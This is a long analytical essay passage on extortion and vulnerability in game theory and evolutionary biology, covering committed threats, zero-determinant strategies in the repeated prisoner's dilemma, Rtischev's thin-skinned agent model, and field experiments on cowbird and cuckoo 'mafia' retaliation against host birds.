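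Threateners may not win the race to commit first, because a target can also commit early, and several targets might cooperate to make refusal the norm. But the argument that good predictors never threaten people who refuse assumes that the target commits first, and the threatener has just as much reason to commit first.

### Extortion without threats of harm

An extorter who can commit doesn't need to threaten harm directly. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* that promising to reward someone else can be enough. In their example, Bob chooses the row and a third person, Carol, chooses the column. Bob's payoff is listed first.

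| | Carol plays left | Carol plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bob plays top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Bob plays bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Without outside interference, Bob plays bottom, Carol plays right, and both get 10. Alice, who isn't part of the game, tells Bob to pay her 2, or she will give Carol 3 whenever Carol plays left. If he refuses, Carol does better by playing left whatever he does, so he ends up with 6 instead of the 8 he would have after paying. Alice could have demanded anything below 4, and she only needed to promise Carol a little more than 2.

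Ramírez and colleagues found that 56.25% of all games with two players and two options each are vulnerable to this kind of extortion. These are the games in which at least one player gets their best possible outcome, and the most vulnerable are those in which both do. The extortion requires binding promises, which ordinary contracts can provide and automatically enforced blockchain contracts make easier.

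*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, has an even stranger result. In its main example, Bob and Alice would normally get 10 each. Alice demands 3 from Bob and promises that if he refuses, she will give *him* 2 whenever he plays top. If he pays, he gets 7 and she gets 13. If he refuses, the reward makes top his best move, she adjusts to this, and he ends up with 6 while she gets 12. She gets more than 10 either way, so she has no credibility problem. On Elhauge's test, her proposal is only a warning, because she would gain by offering the reward even if she couldn't demand anything first.

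These results depend on people responding as the theory predicts. In the 2023 simulations, agents who learned by trial and error didn't always reach the predicted outcome, and in those cases an outside extorter may do better by making no offer. The power to make payments can also do harm. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) found that committing to payments and a single fixed action helps in some games and hurts in others. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), which studies advisers and the people they advise, found that when both sides can promise payments at the same time, some stable outcomes are worse overall than any that exist without those promises.

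The ability to commit to rewards makes caring agents easier to threaten. Suppose a farmer treats her animals well because cruelty would cost her $50 in lost customers, and Bob would pay up to $1,000 to keep them well treated. Alice has no animals and no power over the farm. But if she can bind herself to pay the farmer $60 for treating the animals cruelly, she can demand several hundred dollars from Bob for not making that commitment.

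### What refusal costs people who care

Any agent can adopt a refusal policy, whatever it values. If threateners believed the policy and had no other reason to carry out threats, a person who cared about every animal would be as safe as someone who cared about none. The person who cares about animals is more exposed when some threateners make threats anyway, because they committed first, misjudged the target or wanted to impress an audience.

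Refusing a demand for $1,000 costs less on average than paying it only if the share of threateners who would carry out the threat anyway is below $1,000 divided by the harm they would do, measured in dollars.

| Harm to the target if the threat is carried out | Share of undeterred threateners at which paying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50% |
| $10,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | 1% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% |

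Someone who would lose the equivalent of $1,000,000 needs refusal to deter almost every threatener. If an extorter demanded more, paying would become less attractive, but the average loss from refusing would stay just as high. Refusal is also harder to believe from someone who cares a great deal, since Alice knows how tempted they will be to give in once the threat is real. This is one reason some researchers would rather redirect threats towards a harmless substitute goal.

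Sharing a value with others can make refusal harder still. Suppose ten people care about the animals that Alice threatens, any one of them can stop her by giving in, and each decides independently. If each gives in only 4% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that someone will, which is enough to make her threat worthwhile. Baumann points out that each of them also has a reason to hold out and hope that someone else gives in, which works in their favour. But if one of them is known to give in, the other nine gain little from a strict refusal policy.

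Caring also gives people a reason to refuse that selfish people lack. If Bob cares about the other people Alice might threaten, he counts it as a benefit that his refusal may discourage her. A selfish target would ignore that benefit and pay whenever paying was cheaper. Bob's reason only holds if refusing does discourage her. If she wants to set an example for nineteen other shopkeepers, his refusal gives her the opportunity, and the harm falls on what he was trying to protect.

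## Evolutionary models of vulnerable and invulnerable agents

Whatever policy they adopt, some agents who care about what others can harm will probably lose some bargains. The argument from extortion succeeds only if those losses also shrink these agents' share of the population, or of its resources, over time. Evolutionary game theory studies such changes. In its standard models, each player follows a fixed behavioural rule, and rules with higher payoffs become more common in the next generation.

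A player that only follows a rule has no preferences, so nobody can threaten anything it values. The indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, gives players preferences and has them choose rationally, given what they want and what they expect others to do. Selection then acts on the preferences, but only through material results. If Bob pays Alice to spare some animals, the payment makes his kind of preference less likely to spread, but if he refuses and she harms them, his grief has no effect on selection.

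### When preferences pay

Preferences that ignore one's own material interest can still benefit the person who holds them if others can see those preferences. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, illustrates this with two people fishing in the same lake, where one person's effort makes the other's less productive. If both care only about their own results, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and would give up $1 to cost the other more than $2, the spiteful person raises their effort to 4.52, and the other, expecting this, cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful person then earns 16.02 and the other 14.98, so spite can spread while it is rare, although two spiteful people earn 14.81 each.

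If each person's effort makes the other's more productive, caring about others is an advantage instead. Changing one number in Alger's formula from −½ to +½ turns the lake into a joint project, on which two selfish people earn 44.4 each. Someone who would give up $1 to earn a partner more than $3 works harder, the partner responds by working harder too, and the altruist earns 44.6. The partner earns 46.5, but the altruist still earns more than selfish people who are paired with each other. Concern for others can therefore spread even among strangers who meet at random.

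Both effects depend on people being able to see each other's preferences. When preferences are hidden and people in a large population meet at random, selection favours those who maximize their own material payoff. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the approach to AI, and treats a visible choice of a moral AI system as a commitment by its user. In a 1987 model by the economist Robert Frank, a conscience that others can partly detect also serves as a commitment.

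Dividing a fixed prize is closer to the lake than to the joint project, and it is where vulnerability to harm does most damage.

### Thick skins and thin skins

Dimitry Rtischev's *Evolution of vulnerability to pain in interpersonal relations as a strategic trait* (2010) starts from the observation that animals usually evolve defenses against their own species' weapons, yet people can easily hurt one another, sometimes with a few words. Rtischev asked whether this vulnerability could have helped those who had it.

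In the model, a population contains thick-skinned agents, who fight without much pain, and thin-skinned agents, who suffer badly in any fight. They meet in pairs, see each other's type, and divide a prize worth 1. Each simultaneously demands either half the prize or all of it. If both demand half, they split it. If only one demands all, that agent gets everything. If both demand all, they fight.

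Suppose that when two thick-skinned agents fight, they waste most of the prize and get 0.1 each. A thick-skinned agent who fights a thin-skinned one gets 0.8, and a thin-skinned agent gets −2 from any fight.

| Pair | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two thick-skinned agents | Both demand everything and fight | 0.1 each |
| One of each | The thick-skinned agent demands everything and the other gives way | 1 for thick, 0 for thin |
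| Two thin-skinned agents | They usually avoid a fight | 0.4 each on average |

A thick-skinned agent does better by demanding everything whatever the other does. If the other demands half, it gets 1 instead of 0.5. If the other demands everything, it gets 0.1 or 0.8 instead of nothing. A thin-skinned opponent can work this out, so it gives way and gets 0 rather than −2. The thick-skinned agent takes the whole prize without anyone fighting or getting hurt.

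Two thin-skinned agents play a version of Chicken, in which each wants to demand everything if the other will back down. In equilibrium, each demands everything one time in five and otherwise demands half. Demanding half then earns 0.5 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.4. Demanding everything earns 1 four times out of five and −2 otherwise, which also averages 0.4.

If pairs form at random, only thick-skinned agents survive, whatever the starting mix, because they earn more than thin-skinned agents against either type of opponent. Against a thick-skinned opponent, thick-skinned agents earn 0.1 and thin-skinned agents earn nothing. Against a thin-skinned opponent, they earn 1 and 0.4 respectively. Each agent ends up earning 0.1, whereas each would have earned 0.4 in a thin-skinned population.

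The result depends on assortment, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than chance. It runs from 0, when agents meet at random, to 1, when they meet only their own type. When thin-skinned agents are very rare, the chance that one meets another equals the degree of assortment, *a*. They earn 0.4*a* on average while the thick-skinned majority earns 0.1, so they can start to spread once *a* exceeds 0.25. When thick-skinned agents are very rare, they earn 1 − 0.9*a* on average while the thin-skinned majority earns 0.4, so they die out once *a* exceeds about 0.67.

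Between those limits both types persist. At an assortment of 0.5, thin-skinned agents make up 40% of the population. A thin-skinned agent then meets another thin-skinned agent 70% of the time, while a thick-skinned agent meets one 20% of the time, and both types earn 0.28 on average.

### More pain, less information

Making thin-skinned agents more vulnerable helps them. If a fight is worth −10 to them instead of −2, each demands everything only one time in 21, so they fight each other less and earn about 0.48. They still give way to thick-skinned agents, but they already earned nothing in those encounters. If a fight were worth more than −0.125 to them, however, two thin-skinned agents would earn less together than two thick-skinned ones. They would then lose their only advantage, and no amount of assortment would let them survive.

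Pain helps more if it doesn't reduce fitness, meaning the material payoff that decides who spreads. Suppose thin-skinned agents dread a fight as if it were worth −2, but come away with 0.1, as thick-skinned agents do. They fight as rarely as before and do better when a fight happens. Rtischev conjectured that evolution would therefore favour pain that exaggerates the real injury. This version is closest to the case of values, because suffering on someone else's planet may horrify Bob without reducing his resources.

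Thin-skinned agents do worse when they can recognise the other's type. When they can't tell which type they face, demanding everything is riskier, so they do it less often and avoid more fights with one another. Thick-skinned agents demand everything either way. Rtischev contrasted this with the trust game, in which better information helps trustworthy people because others are then willing to trust them.

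The table shows the effect of each change on its own. In the last row, one agent, chosen at random, announces its demand first. When two thin-skinned agents meet under this rule, the one who goes first takes everything, and they never fight.

| Version of the model | Thin skins appear above an assortment of | Their share at 0.5 | They take over above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.25 | 40% | 0.67 |
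| A fight is worth −10 to them | 0.21 | 65% | 0.58 |
| Pain doesn't reduce fitness | 0.21 | 68% | 0.57 |
| Nobody can see the other's type | 0.20 | 67% | 0.65 |
| Types are visible and demands come in turn | 0.20 | 75% | 0.56 |

None of these changes lets thin skins survive purely random meetings. Doves do survive them in the older Hawk–Dove model, because two hawks hurt each other so badly that a dove who walks away with nothing does better. Rtischev pointed out that doves survive only because hawks stupidly fight every time, even when the harm outweighs the prize. If hawks could choose to back down, doves would die out too. A caring agent therefore can't count on callous rivals destroying one another, unless those rivals are very bad at avoiding ruinous fights.

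The model also describes agents who are easy to conquer better than agents who are easy to extort. A thick-skinned agent expects 0.8 from fighting a thin-skinned one and 0.5 from splitting the prize, so it prefers to fight. By Elhauge's test its aggression is not contrived, and a policy of refusing to give in would not stop it. If the thick-skinned agent expected only 0.3 from the fight, a thin-skinned agent could get half the prize by binding itself to fight for it. But Rtischev's agents can't bind themselves, and the model rules out payoffs that low.

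### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Biologists and economists have a different model of extortion, in which neither player is weaker than the other. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always gets more by defecting in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

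Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player in this game can force an unequal split on the other, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible. They called the strategies "zero-determinant" because a determinant equals zero in one step of the algebra.

Suppose Alice wants her average payoff to exceed 1, the payoff from mutual defection, by three times as much as Bob's does. She only needs to remember the last round and follow the probabilities below.

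| Last round | Alice's gain above 1, minus three times Bob's | Chance that Alice cooperates next | Change in her chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Alice cooperated, Bob defected | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Alice defected, Bob cooperated | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the difference between Alice's chance of cooperating next and her latest move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game she must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back, so this column has to average zero. The second column is 26 times the last one, so it also averages zero, which means Alice's gain is three times Bob's in the long run, whatever he does.

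If Bob always defects, both get 1. If he always cooperates, Alice still defects in four rounds out of eleven, and she averages about 3.73 while he averages about 1.91, the most he can get. Anything that raises his score raises hers by three times as much, so if Bob keeps adjusting his play to improve his own score, he will end up cooperating all the time. Press and Dyson simulated opponents who learned this way against an extortion factor of 5, and all of them ended up giving Alice the maximum.

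Bob can resist only by accepting less than he could get, in the hope that Alice will settle for a smaller extortion factor. Press and Dyson noted that this is futile if she has set her strategy and will not reconsider it. Bob then faces the same problem as anyone who refuses someone already committed to a threat. Experimenters have since put real people in Bob's position.

The word "extortion" is a little misleading here, because Bob never averages less than 1, which is what both would get if they defected. Alice takes most of the gains from cooperation, like the builder who threatens to walk away from a profitable job. The exact ratio depends on long-run averages converging. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, drops that assumption and replaces the ratio with an inequality.

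### Why extorters do badly against each other

If Alice meets another extorter, each insists on gaining three times as much as the other. Both can be satisfied only if neither gains anything, so they defect forever and get 1 each.

This matters because a successful strategy spreads, and its users then meet one another more often. The effect is clear when extorters compete with players who use win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating their last move if it earned 3 or 5 and changing it if it earned 0 or 1. With Alice's probabilities, the average payoffs are as follows.

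| | Against an extorter | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter earns | 1 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift earns | 1.45 | 3 |

The extorter outscores its opponent by 2.36 to 1.45. But the opponent earns more than the extorter does against both extorters and its own type, so extorters die out in a large population. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found the same result for a related strategy that holds its opponent's score at 2. It won every match against win-stay, lose-shift but went extinct whatever its starting share of the population.

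Extorters do better against naive victims. Among players who always cooperate, they spread until they make up about 44% of the population, then stop because they meet each other too often. This mixture is fragile, since players who always defect can exploit the cooperators even more than extorters can.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extorters can help cooperation evolve. A few win-stay, lose-shift players can't invade a population that always defects, because they average only 0.5 against defectors, who earn 1 from each other. Extorters also earn 1 in such a population, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once extorters are common, win-stay, lose-shift players can displace them.

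### Where extortion survives

These results weaken in small populations. In a population of two, a player spreads by earning more than the other, which extorters are good at. With Alice's probabilities, a lone extorter still earns more than the average win-stay, lose-shift player in a group of three, but less in a group of four. When Hilbe and his co-authors let players use any strategy that remembers one round, selection stopped favouring extortion once the population exceeded about ten.

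Extortion can also last when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it, because successful extorters then never play against each other. But they must also avoid switching to constant defection once their victims always cooperate. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the gains on average. The hosts benefited from changing slowly, and a caring agent could also be slow to change.

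Extorters could also avoid the problem by recognising each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag, and use a zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. Against players who always defect, this group takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. They expected the advantage to be short-lived because other players would evolve countermeasures, such as copying the tag. Secure identification would make this harder. Callous agents who could trust one another and extort only outsiders would be much more dangerous than the extorters in the basic model.

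### Generosity in large populations

Generous strategies reverse Alice's rule. Either both players get the full payoff from mutual cooperation, or the generous player gets less than the opponent.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that generous strategies win in all but the smallest populations. In their main simulation, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, so two cooperators earn 2 each. They started a thousand populations of 100 players with extortion strategies and let players copy others who earned more. The populations moved steadily towards generosity. When players could use any strategy that remembers one round, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

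Exploiters can invade a population whose strategy is too generous. For a generous zero-determinant strategy to resist every rival in a population of 100, an opponent who disrupts cooperation must lose at least 51% as much as the generous player does. Two generous players lose nothing against each other, which is why the strategy does so well once it is common.

These results don't show that caring values win, because the models show strategies spreading, and selfish and caring players can copy the same ones. A selfish player could adopt a generous strategy because it earns more, and a caring player could adopt an extortionate one to raise money for a good cause. Caring agents are at a disadvantage only if defecting is harder for them, for example because it hurts people they care about. Rtischev's model is about this difference between players, which Press and Dyson's model leaves out.

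### Partners who can leave

In the standard repeated game, players stay together until the game ends. Recent models let them leave, which makes Alice's kind of extortion much harder. If she cooperates and Bob defects, she needs later rounds to restore the ratio between their payoffs, but he can take his 5 and leave. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proved that with these payoffs no strategy can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' total payoffs if the opponent can leave after any round. The most Alice can do is tie a weighted sum of their payoffs to the length of the relationship, by cooperating with the same probability every round.

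The option to leave a partner can also produce the assortment that vulnerable agents need. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 players who could leave a partner after any round and knew nothing about the next one's past. Players could therefore cheat one partner and move on to another, and in every equilibrium with cooperation, at least some new partnerships have to begin with defection. Average cooperation was still 42% higher than without the option to leave. Cooperative pairs tend to stay together, so cooperators interact with each other more often than they would by chance, even though nobody can identify them in advance.

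If Rtischev's agents could do the same, thin-skinned ones would have a reason to leave thick-skinned partners and stay with each other. How much that would help depends on which agents are still looking for partners. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) models a drawback of partner choice, which is that people who can easily replace their partners have less reason to protect them. They therefore help when others are watching and leave when a partner is in real trouble.

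None of this protects Bob from Alice's button, which works whether or not he deals with her.

### A future of few, long-lived agents

In evolutionary models, types with higher payoffs spread because they gain more descendants or imitators. Agents who live for millions of years and never change their goals might have neither. Some results still hold if we interpret a type's share of the population as its share of wealth, provided that wealth grows in proportion to payoffs and that richer types have proportionately more encounters. Invulnerable agents would then accumulate most of the resources without anyone reproducing or changing their goals.

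The same change may remove the limit on extortion. Extorters do badly in large populations because their success produces more extorters, and they do badly against each other. An extorter that lives forever and makes no copies never has to meet another. Against nine players who always cooperate, using the payoffs above, it would earn 3.73 per round indefinitely while they averaged 2.88. The others could still learn to resist, since an agent can change its strategy while keeping its goals, but they would have to do so deliberately because selection would not remove the extorter.

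Random meetings are also unlikely. In Rtischev's model, both vulnerable and callous agents would rather meet vulnerable partners, so the outcome depends on who gets to choose. If vulnerable agents can pick their partners and exclude others, they will meet each other more often and may do well. If callous agents can seek them out, vulnerable agents will meet callous ones more often than under random matching, and do worse. An extorter who can strike from a distance can target vulnerable agents without their consent.

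The models with large populations also assume that no single player matters much. If a few agents controlled most resources, one bargain could matter more than thousands of small encounters, and an agent might gain by weakening a rival even at some loss to itself. Extortion does best in such small groups. But these agents could also study one another closely, remember more than the last round and make agreements, none of which the players in these models can do.

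## Field studies: birds that destroy the nests of hosts who reject their eggs

The best-studied candidates for extortion in nature are birds that leave other species to raise their young, a practice called brood parasitism. A female cuckoo or cowbird lays an egg in another bird's nest, and the nest's owners, known as hosts, incubate it and feed the chick. The hosts usually lose some of their own offspring as a result. Brown-headed cowbirds, which are common across North America, regularly use more than a hundred host species. Their chicks tend to hatch earlier and grow larger than the hosts' own, so they get more of the food.

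Some hosts throw the foreign egg out, but many keep it even when it looks nothing like theirs. One explanation is that they have not had enough time to evolve a defence. Another is that removing the egg does too much harm, as it may for Baltimore orioles, which often damage their own eggs while removing a cowbird's. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested a third explanation, that a cuckoo might return to check on its egg and destroy the nest if the egg is gone. Hosts would then do better by keeping it. Biologists now call this the mafia hypothesis.

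Guilford and Read objected in 1990 that a cuckoo would gain nothing by destroying the nest, since this takes effort and does not help the chick that the host has already thrown out. Bob has the same reason to doubt that Alice will press her button once he has refused to pay.

### Cuckoos and magpies

Manuel Soler and three colleagues published the first experimental test in 1995, using great spotted cuckoos and the magpies that raise their young. They removed the cuckoo eggs from some magpie nests, as if the magpies had rejected them, and left them in others. Predators attacked the nests without cuckoo eggs significantly more often. Soler told the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* (1997) that predators had struck most of the experimental nests, which astonished the team because they had never seen cuckoos attack a nest.

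It is less clear that magpies gain much by complying. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, a study of the same two species in southern Spain, reports that magpies naturally reject only about 5% of cuckoo eggs. But magpie chicks rarely fledge from nests that contain a cuckoo, because the cuckoo hatches sooner and grows faster. A magpie that accepts the egg will usually lose its own brood anyway, so the threat of nest destruction gives it little reason to accept.

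### Cowbirds and warblers

*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) gives stronger evidence, because its experiment also tested what was destroying the nests. The hosts were prothonotary warblers, songbirds that nest in holes in the flooded forests of southern Illinois. They weigh about 15 grams, less than half as much as a female cowbird.

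Hoover had been monitoring the warblers for a decade in nest boxes on greased poles, which kept out raccoons and snakes, according to Science News' *Mafia Cowbirds* (2007). About 95% of these nests succeeded, whether or not they contained cowbird eggs. In 2002, as part of a separate project, researchers removed the cowbird eggs from 50 nests, and only 60% of those succeeded.

This suggested retaliation, but there was another possible explanation. Arcese, Smith and Hatch had argued in 1996, from work on song sparrows, that cowbirds "farm" their hosts. A cowbird needs to lay while the host is laying, so a nest at a later stage is no use to it. If it destroys that nest, the host will usually build another, and the cowbird gets another chance to lay. Cowbirds can farm hosts that never received an egg to reject, so a willingness to accept eggs doesn't protect those hosts.

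Hoover and Robinson separated the two explanations by varying the size of the boxes' entrance holes. Both birds could fit through a 44 mm hole, but only warblers could fit through a 32 mm one. Between 2003 and 2006 the researchers assigned 182 nests, each from a different pair of warblers, to five groups. The two middle columns below give the losses they expected from farming alone and from retaliation alone.

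| Treatment | Nests | Farming alone | Retaliation alone | Nests destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbird eggs removed, entrance left wide | 46 | Moderate | Moderate | 56% |
| No cowbird egg laid, entrance left wide | 72 | Moderate | Low | 20% |
| Cowbird eggs left in place, entrance left wide | 32 | Low | Low | 6% |
| Cowbird eggs removed, entrance then narrowed | 16 | Low | Low | 0% |
| Entrance narrow from the start | 16 | Low | Low | 0% |

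Hoover and Robinson concluded that cowbirds both farm and retaliate. Farming explains the losses among nests that never had a cowbird egg, but it doesn't explain why losses were much higher among nests from which the researchers had removed one.

The researchers also ruled out desertion caused by the loss of eggs, because nests with narrowed entrances had lost their cowbird eggs too and none of them failed in this way. Disturbance alone can't explain the difference either, since the researchers reached into every nest once at the start of incubation. Another 17 nests without cowbird eggs, begun after the cowbirds had stopped laying for the year, all escaped destruction although their entrances were wide enough for cowbirds to enter. Cowbirds apparently attack nests only while they can still lay in the replacement nests.

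The destruction may not be retaliation. A cowbird knows the location of a nest it has laid in, but it may never have found some of the nests where no cowbird laid. If cowbirds simply destroy any nest they know of that contains no cowbird egg, they will destroy more of the nests that have lost a cowbird egg, without reacting to the rejection itself. Either way, the warbler protects its nest by keeping the egg.

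### What the warblers gain by complying

Nests from which the researchers removed cowbird eggs, as if the warblers had rejected them, produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests in which they left the eggs. Warblers that kept the cowbird eggs still raised somewhat fewer young than those whose nests cowbirds could never reach.

The cowbirds seem to gain as well. Hoover and Robinson traced the next nests of 20 female warblers that had each lost a nest to suspected cowbird attack, and 85% of those nests received cowbird eggs, compared with 36% of 81 other nests begun in the same period. Destroying a nest creates a new place to lay, which answers part of Guilford and Read's objection. Unlike Alice, who loses $500 by pressing the button, a cowbird may benefit from destroying a nest even if no warbler learns from it. By Elhauge's test, that part of the danger is not contrived.

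The 60% figure probably overstates the penalty for rejection because it compares single nests, not whole seasons. Suppose a nest that keeps its cowbird eggs produces 1 unit of young warblers on average, so a nest in the removal group produces 0.4. If the 56% of pairs that lost their nests all nested again, then kept the cowbird eggs and produced 1 unit, the group's average would be 0.4 + 0.56 = 0.96. Warblers that rejected once and then kept the eggs would have lost only about 4% on average.

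This rough estimate leaves out the effort of building and laying again, the chance that a pair doesn't nest again, and any second brood a pair could have raised after a successful first one. Hoover and Robinson noted that measuring the real pressure on hosts to accept the eggs would also require data on the parents' survival and lifetime breeding success.

The researchers, not the warblers, removed the eggs. Warblers in this population accept cowbird eggs and showed no sign of a useful defence in earlier experiments. The experiment therefore shows what would happen to a warbler that began to reject eggs, but not whether warblers accept them now because they fear retaliation.

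### Tests on other birds

Researchers looked for similar behaviour among great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but didn't find it, according to a 1997 National Wildlife Federation report. Between 2007 and 2009, researchers in southern Spain replaced newly hatched cuckoos with magpie chicks and saw no sign that cuckoos attacked those nests (*Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect*, 2017). They swapped chicks, not eggs, so this wasn't a direct repeat of the 1995 experiment.

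The largest later test concerns dark-eyed juncos, small ground-nesting songbirds, at a research station in Virginia. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, analyzed records from 1990 to 2012, when other researchers removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The nests whose cowbird eggs were removed did better than those where the eggs were left, the opposite of what we would expect if cowbirds retaliated. They also did about as well as the 1,539 nests that had never held a cowbird egg.

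These juncos also had little reason to comply. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced even one junco that survived to leave the nest. Hoover and Robinson had pointed out that threats can't work on hosts that lose their whole brood by accepting the egg, since those hosts save nothing by giving in.

The records did not come from a designed experiment, and researchers removed eggs when the opportunity arose, not at random. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may occur only in certain places or among certain females, or that cowbirds at this site, which arrived only in the 1960s, have not had time to evolve it. They also raise the possibility that cowbirds don't retaliate at all. Six nests had damage that suggested a cowbird attack, but researchers had never removed a cowbird egg from some of them, and one video shows a female cowbird pecking chicks in a nest where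 no cowbird had laid.

On the other hand, there is fairly good evidence that cowbirds destroy nests, whatever their reason. *Cowbird Removal Programs as Ecological Experiments* (1999) describes a site in British Columbia where song sparrow nests failed much less often after researchers removed the cowbirds, while failures stayed high at nearby sites where they did not. But Hoover and Robinson found no clear pattern across such programmes, and many made no difference to nest losses.

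Warblers in boxes may also be unusually easy targets, because a cowbird can find and check a box more easily than a hidden open nest. That matters if the cowbird has to remember where it laid and come back. As of 2022, Turner and colleagues knew of no experiment that had documented retaliation against any cowbird host other than the prothonotary warbler.

### When retaliation pays

Several groups have modelled when retaliation could evolve and whether hosts would then accept foreign eggs. Pagel, Møller and Pomiankowski (*Reduced parasitism by retaliatory cuckoos selects for hosts that rear cuckoo nestlings*, 1998) found that retaliation can evolve if hosts reject neither too often nor too rarely, because a cuckoo has nobody to punish if hosts never reject, and punishment doesn't help if they always do. The cuckoo that destroys a nest must also be likely to lay in the replacement nest itself,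 since otherwise other cuckoos get much of the benefit.

In this model, retaliation makes hosts accept a cuckoo only if those that raise one suffer less parasitism in their later clutches than those that reject, and still have time to raise a brood of their own. Accepting is easier to explain in hosts whose young grow up alongside the parasite, as they do with cowbirds.

In a 1999 model by Robert and colleagues, based on cuckoos and magpies, retaliation and egg rejection rise and fall in endless cycles. Retaliators spread when many hosts reject cuckoo eggs, and this drives out the rejecters. Retaliation is then no longer worth the effort of monitoring nests.

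In these early models each host either always accepted or always rejected foreign eggs. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, added hosts that learn. A conditional host rejects the first foreign egg but accepts the next one if a parasite has destroyed its nest. In their numerical example, a host lays 5 eggs and loses 1 unit of breeding success when a parasite lays in its nest, another if it raises the parasite's chick, and another if it has to nest again.

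| Host's behaviour | Breeding success if the parasite doesn't retaliate | If the parasite retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Rejects, but accepts after retaliation | 4 | 2 |
| Always rejects | 4 | 0 |

A host that accepts at once does better than a conditional one if more than half of the parasites it might meet are retaliators. A host that always rejects never does better than a conditional one, and does worse whenever it meets a retaliator.

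In this example, a parasite that doesn't retaliate lays 20 eggs a season, and a retaliator lays 18 because monitoring and destroying nests takes effort. If all hosts accept at once, the retaliator produces 18 young and the non-retaliator 20. If all hosts are conditional, the retaliator succeeds with every second egg and produces 9 young, while the non-retaliator produces none. Retaliators produce more young as long as fewer than about 68% of hosts accept at once.

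The host and parasite populations evolve in cycles. When few parasites retaliate, conditional hosts spread because rejecting eggs is safe. Retaliators then spread because they are the only parasites whose young conditional hosts will raise. Once most parasites retaliate, hosts do better by accepting eggs at once, and retaliators lose their advantage because there are no rejections to punish. The cycle restarts when rejection is safe again. In theory the types can balance, but any small disturbance sets off ever larger swings.

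Abou Chakra and colleagues answer Guilford and Read that punishment can't help the chick the host threw out, but it can help the next one if the host learns. In their simulations with a wider choice of behaviours, parasites that destroyed nests without coming back, or came back without having destroyed anything, stayed rare. The model also predicts less retaliation when nesting again is harder on hosts, because the risk of losing a nest is then enough to make more hosts accept the parasite's eggs.

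### A model in which giving in never pays

Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer?*, reached the opposite conclusion about hosts, finding that accepting a parasite's egg is not worthwhile for a host under any realistic values of the model's parameters. Parasites that destroy nests always do better in the model than parasites that don't, unless an attack is certain to kill the attacker. Retaliation beats farming when parasites lay in many nests, hosts often reject, and parasites seldom discover the nests that have no parasitic egg.

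The reason is that the host can nest again after the attack. Suppose a host that raises a parasite's chick manages half a normal brood. Suppose also that if it rejects and a parasite destroys its nest, nesting again does it no harm, and the new nest is no more likely than any other to receive a parasitic egg. With a 36% risk, the rate for Hoover and Robinson's other nests, the second attempt is worth 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.82 of a normal brood. With an 85% risk it is worth 0.575. Both are more than the 0.5 the host gets by accepting, so it should reject even if punishment is certain.

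This conclusion assumes that hosts lose nothing by nesting again. At the 85% risk, accepting becomes the better choice if the second attempt reduces the host's breeding success by more than 0.075 of a normal brood, for instance by using up time or energy. If punishment were less certain, the loss would have to be larger. The rough estimate for the warblers also suggests that the result depends on this loss, since they lost almost nothing by rejecting once and giving in later, before counting the effect of nesting again.

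Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, replied with a model that contains both farmers and retaliators. They objected that Hauber's retaliators were no more likely than other parasites to return to the host they had punished, which removes most of the benefit of punishing it. With retaliators that always return, the cycles reappeared and hosts accepted parasite eggs for part of each cycle. Farming did not make hosts more accepting, because a farmer destroys nests before laying in them, so accepting eggs doesn't protect the host.

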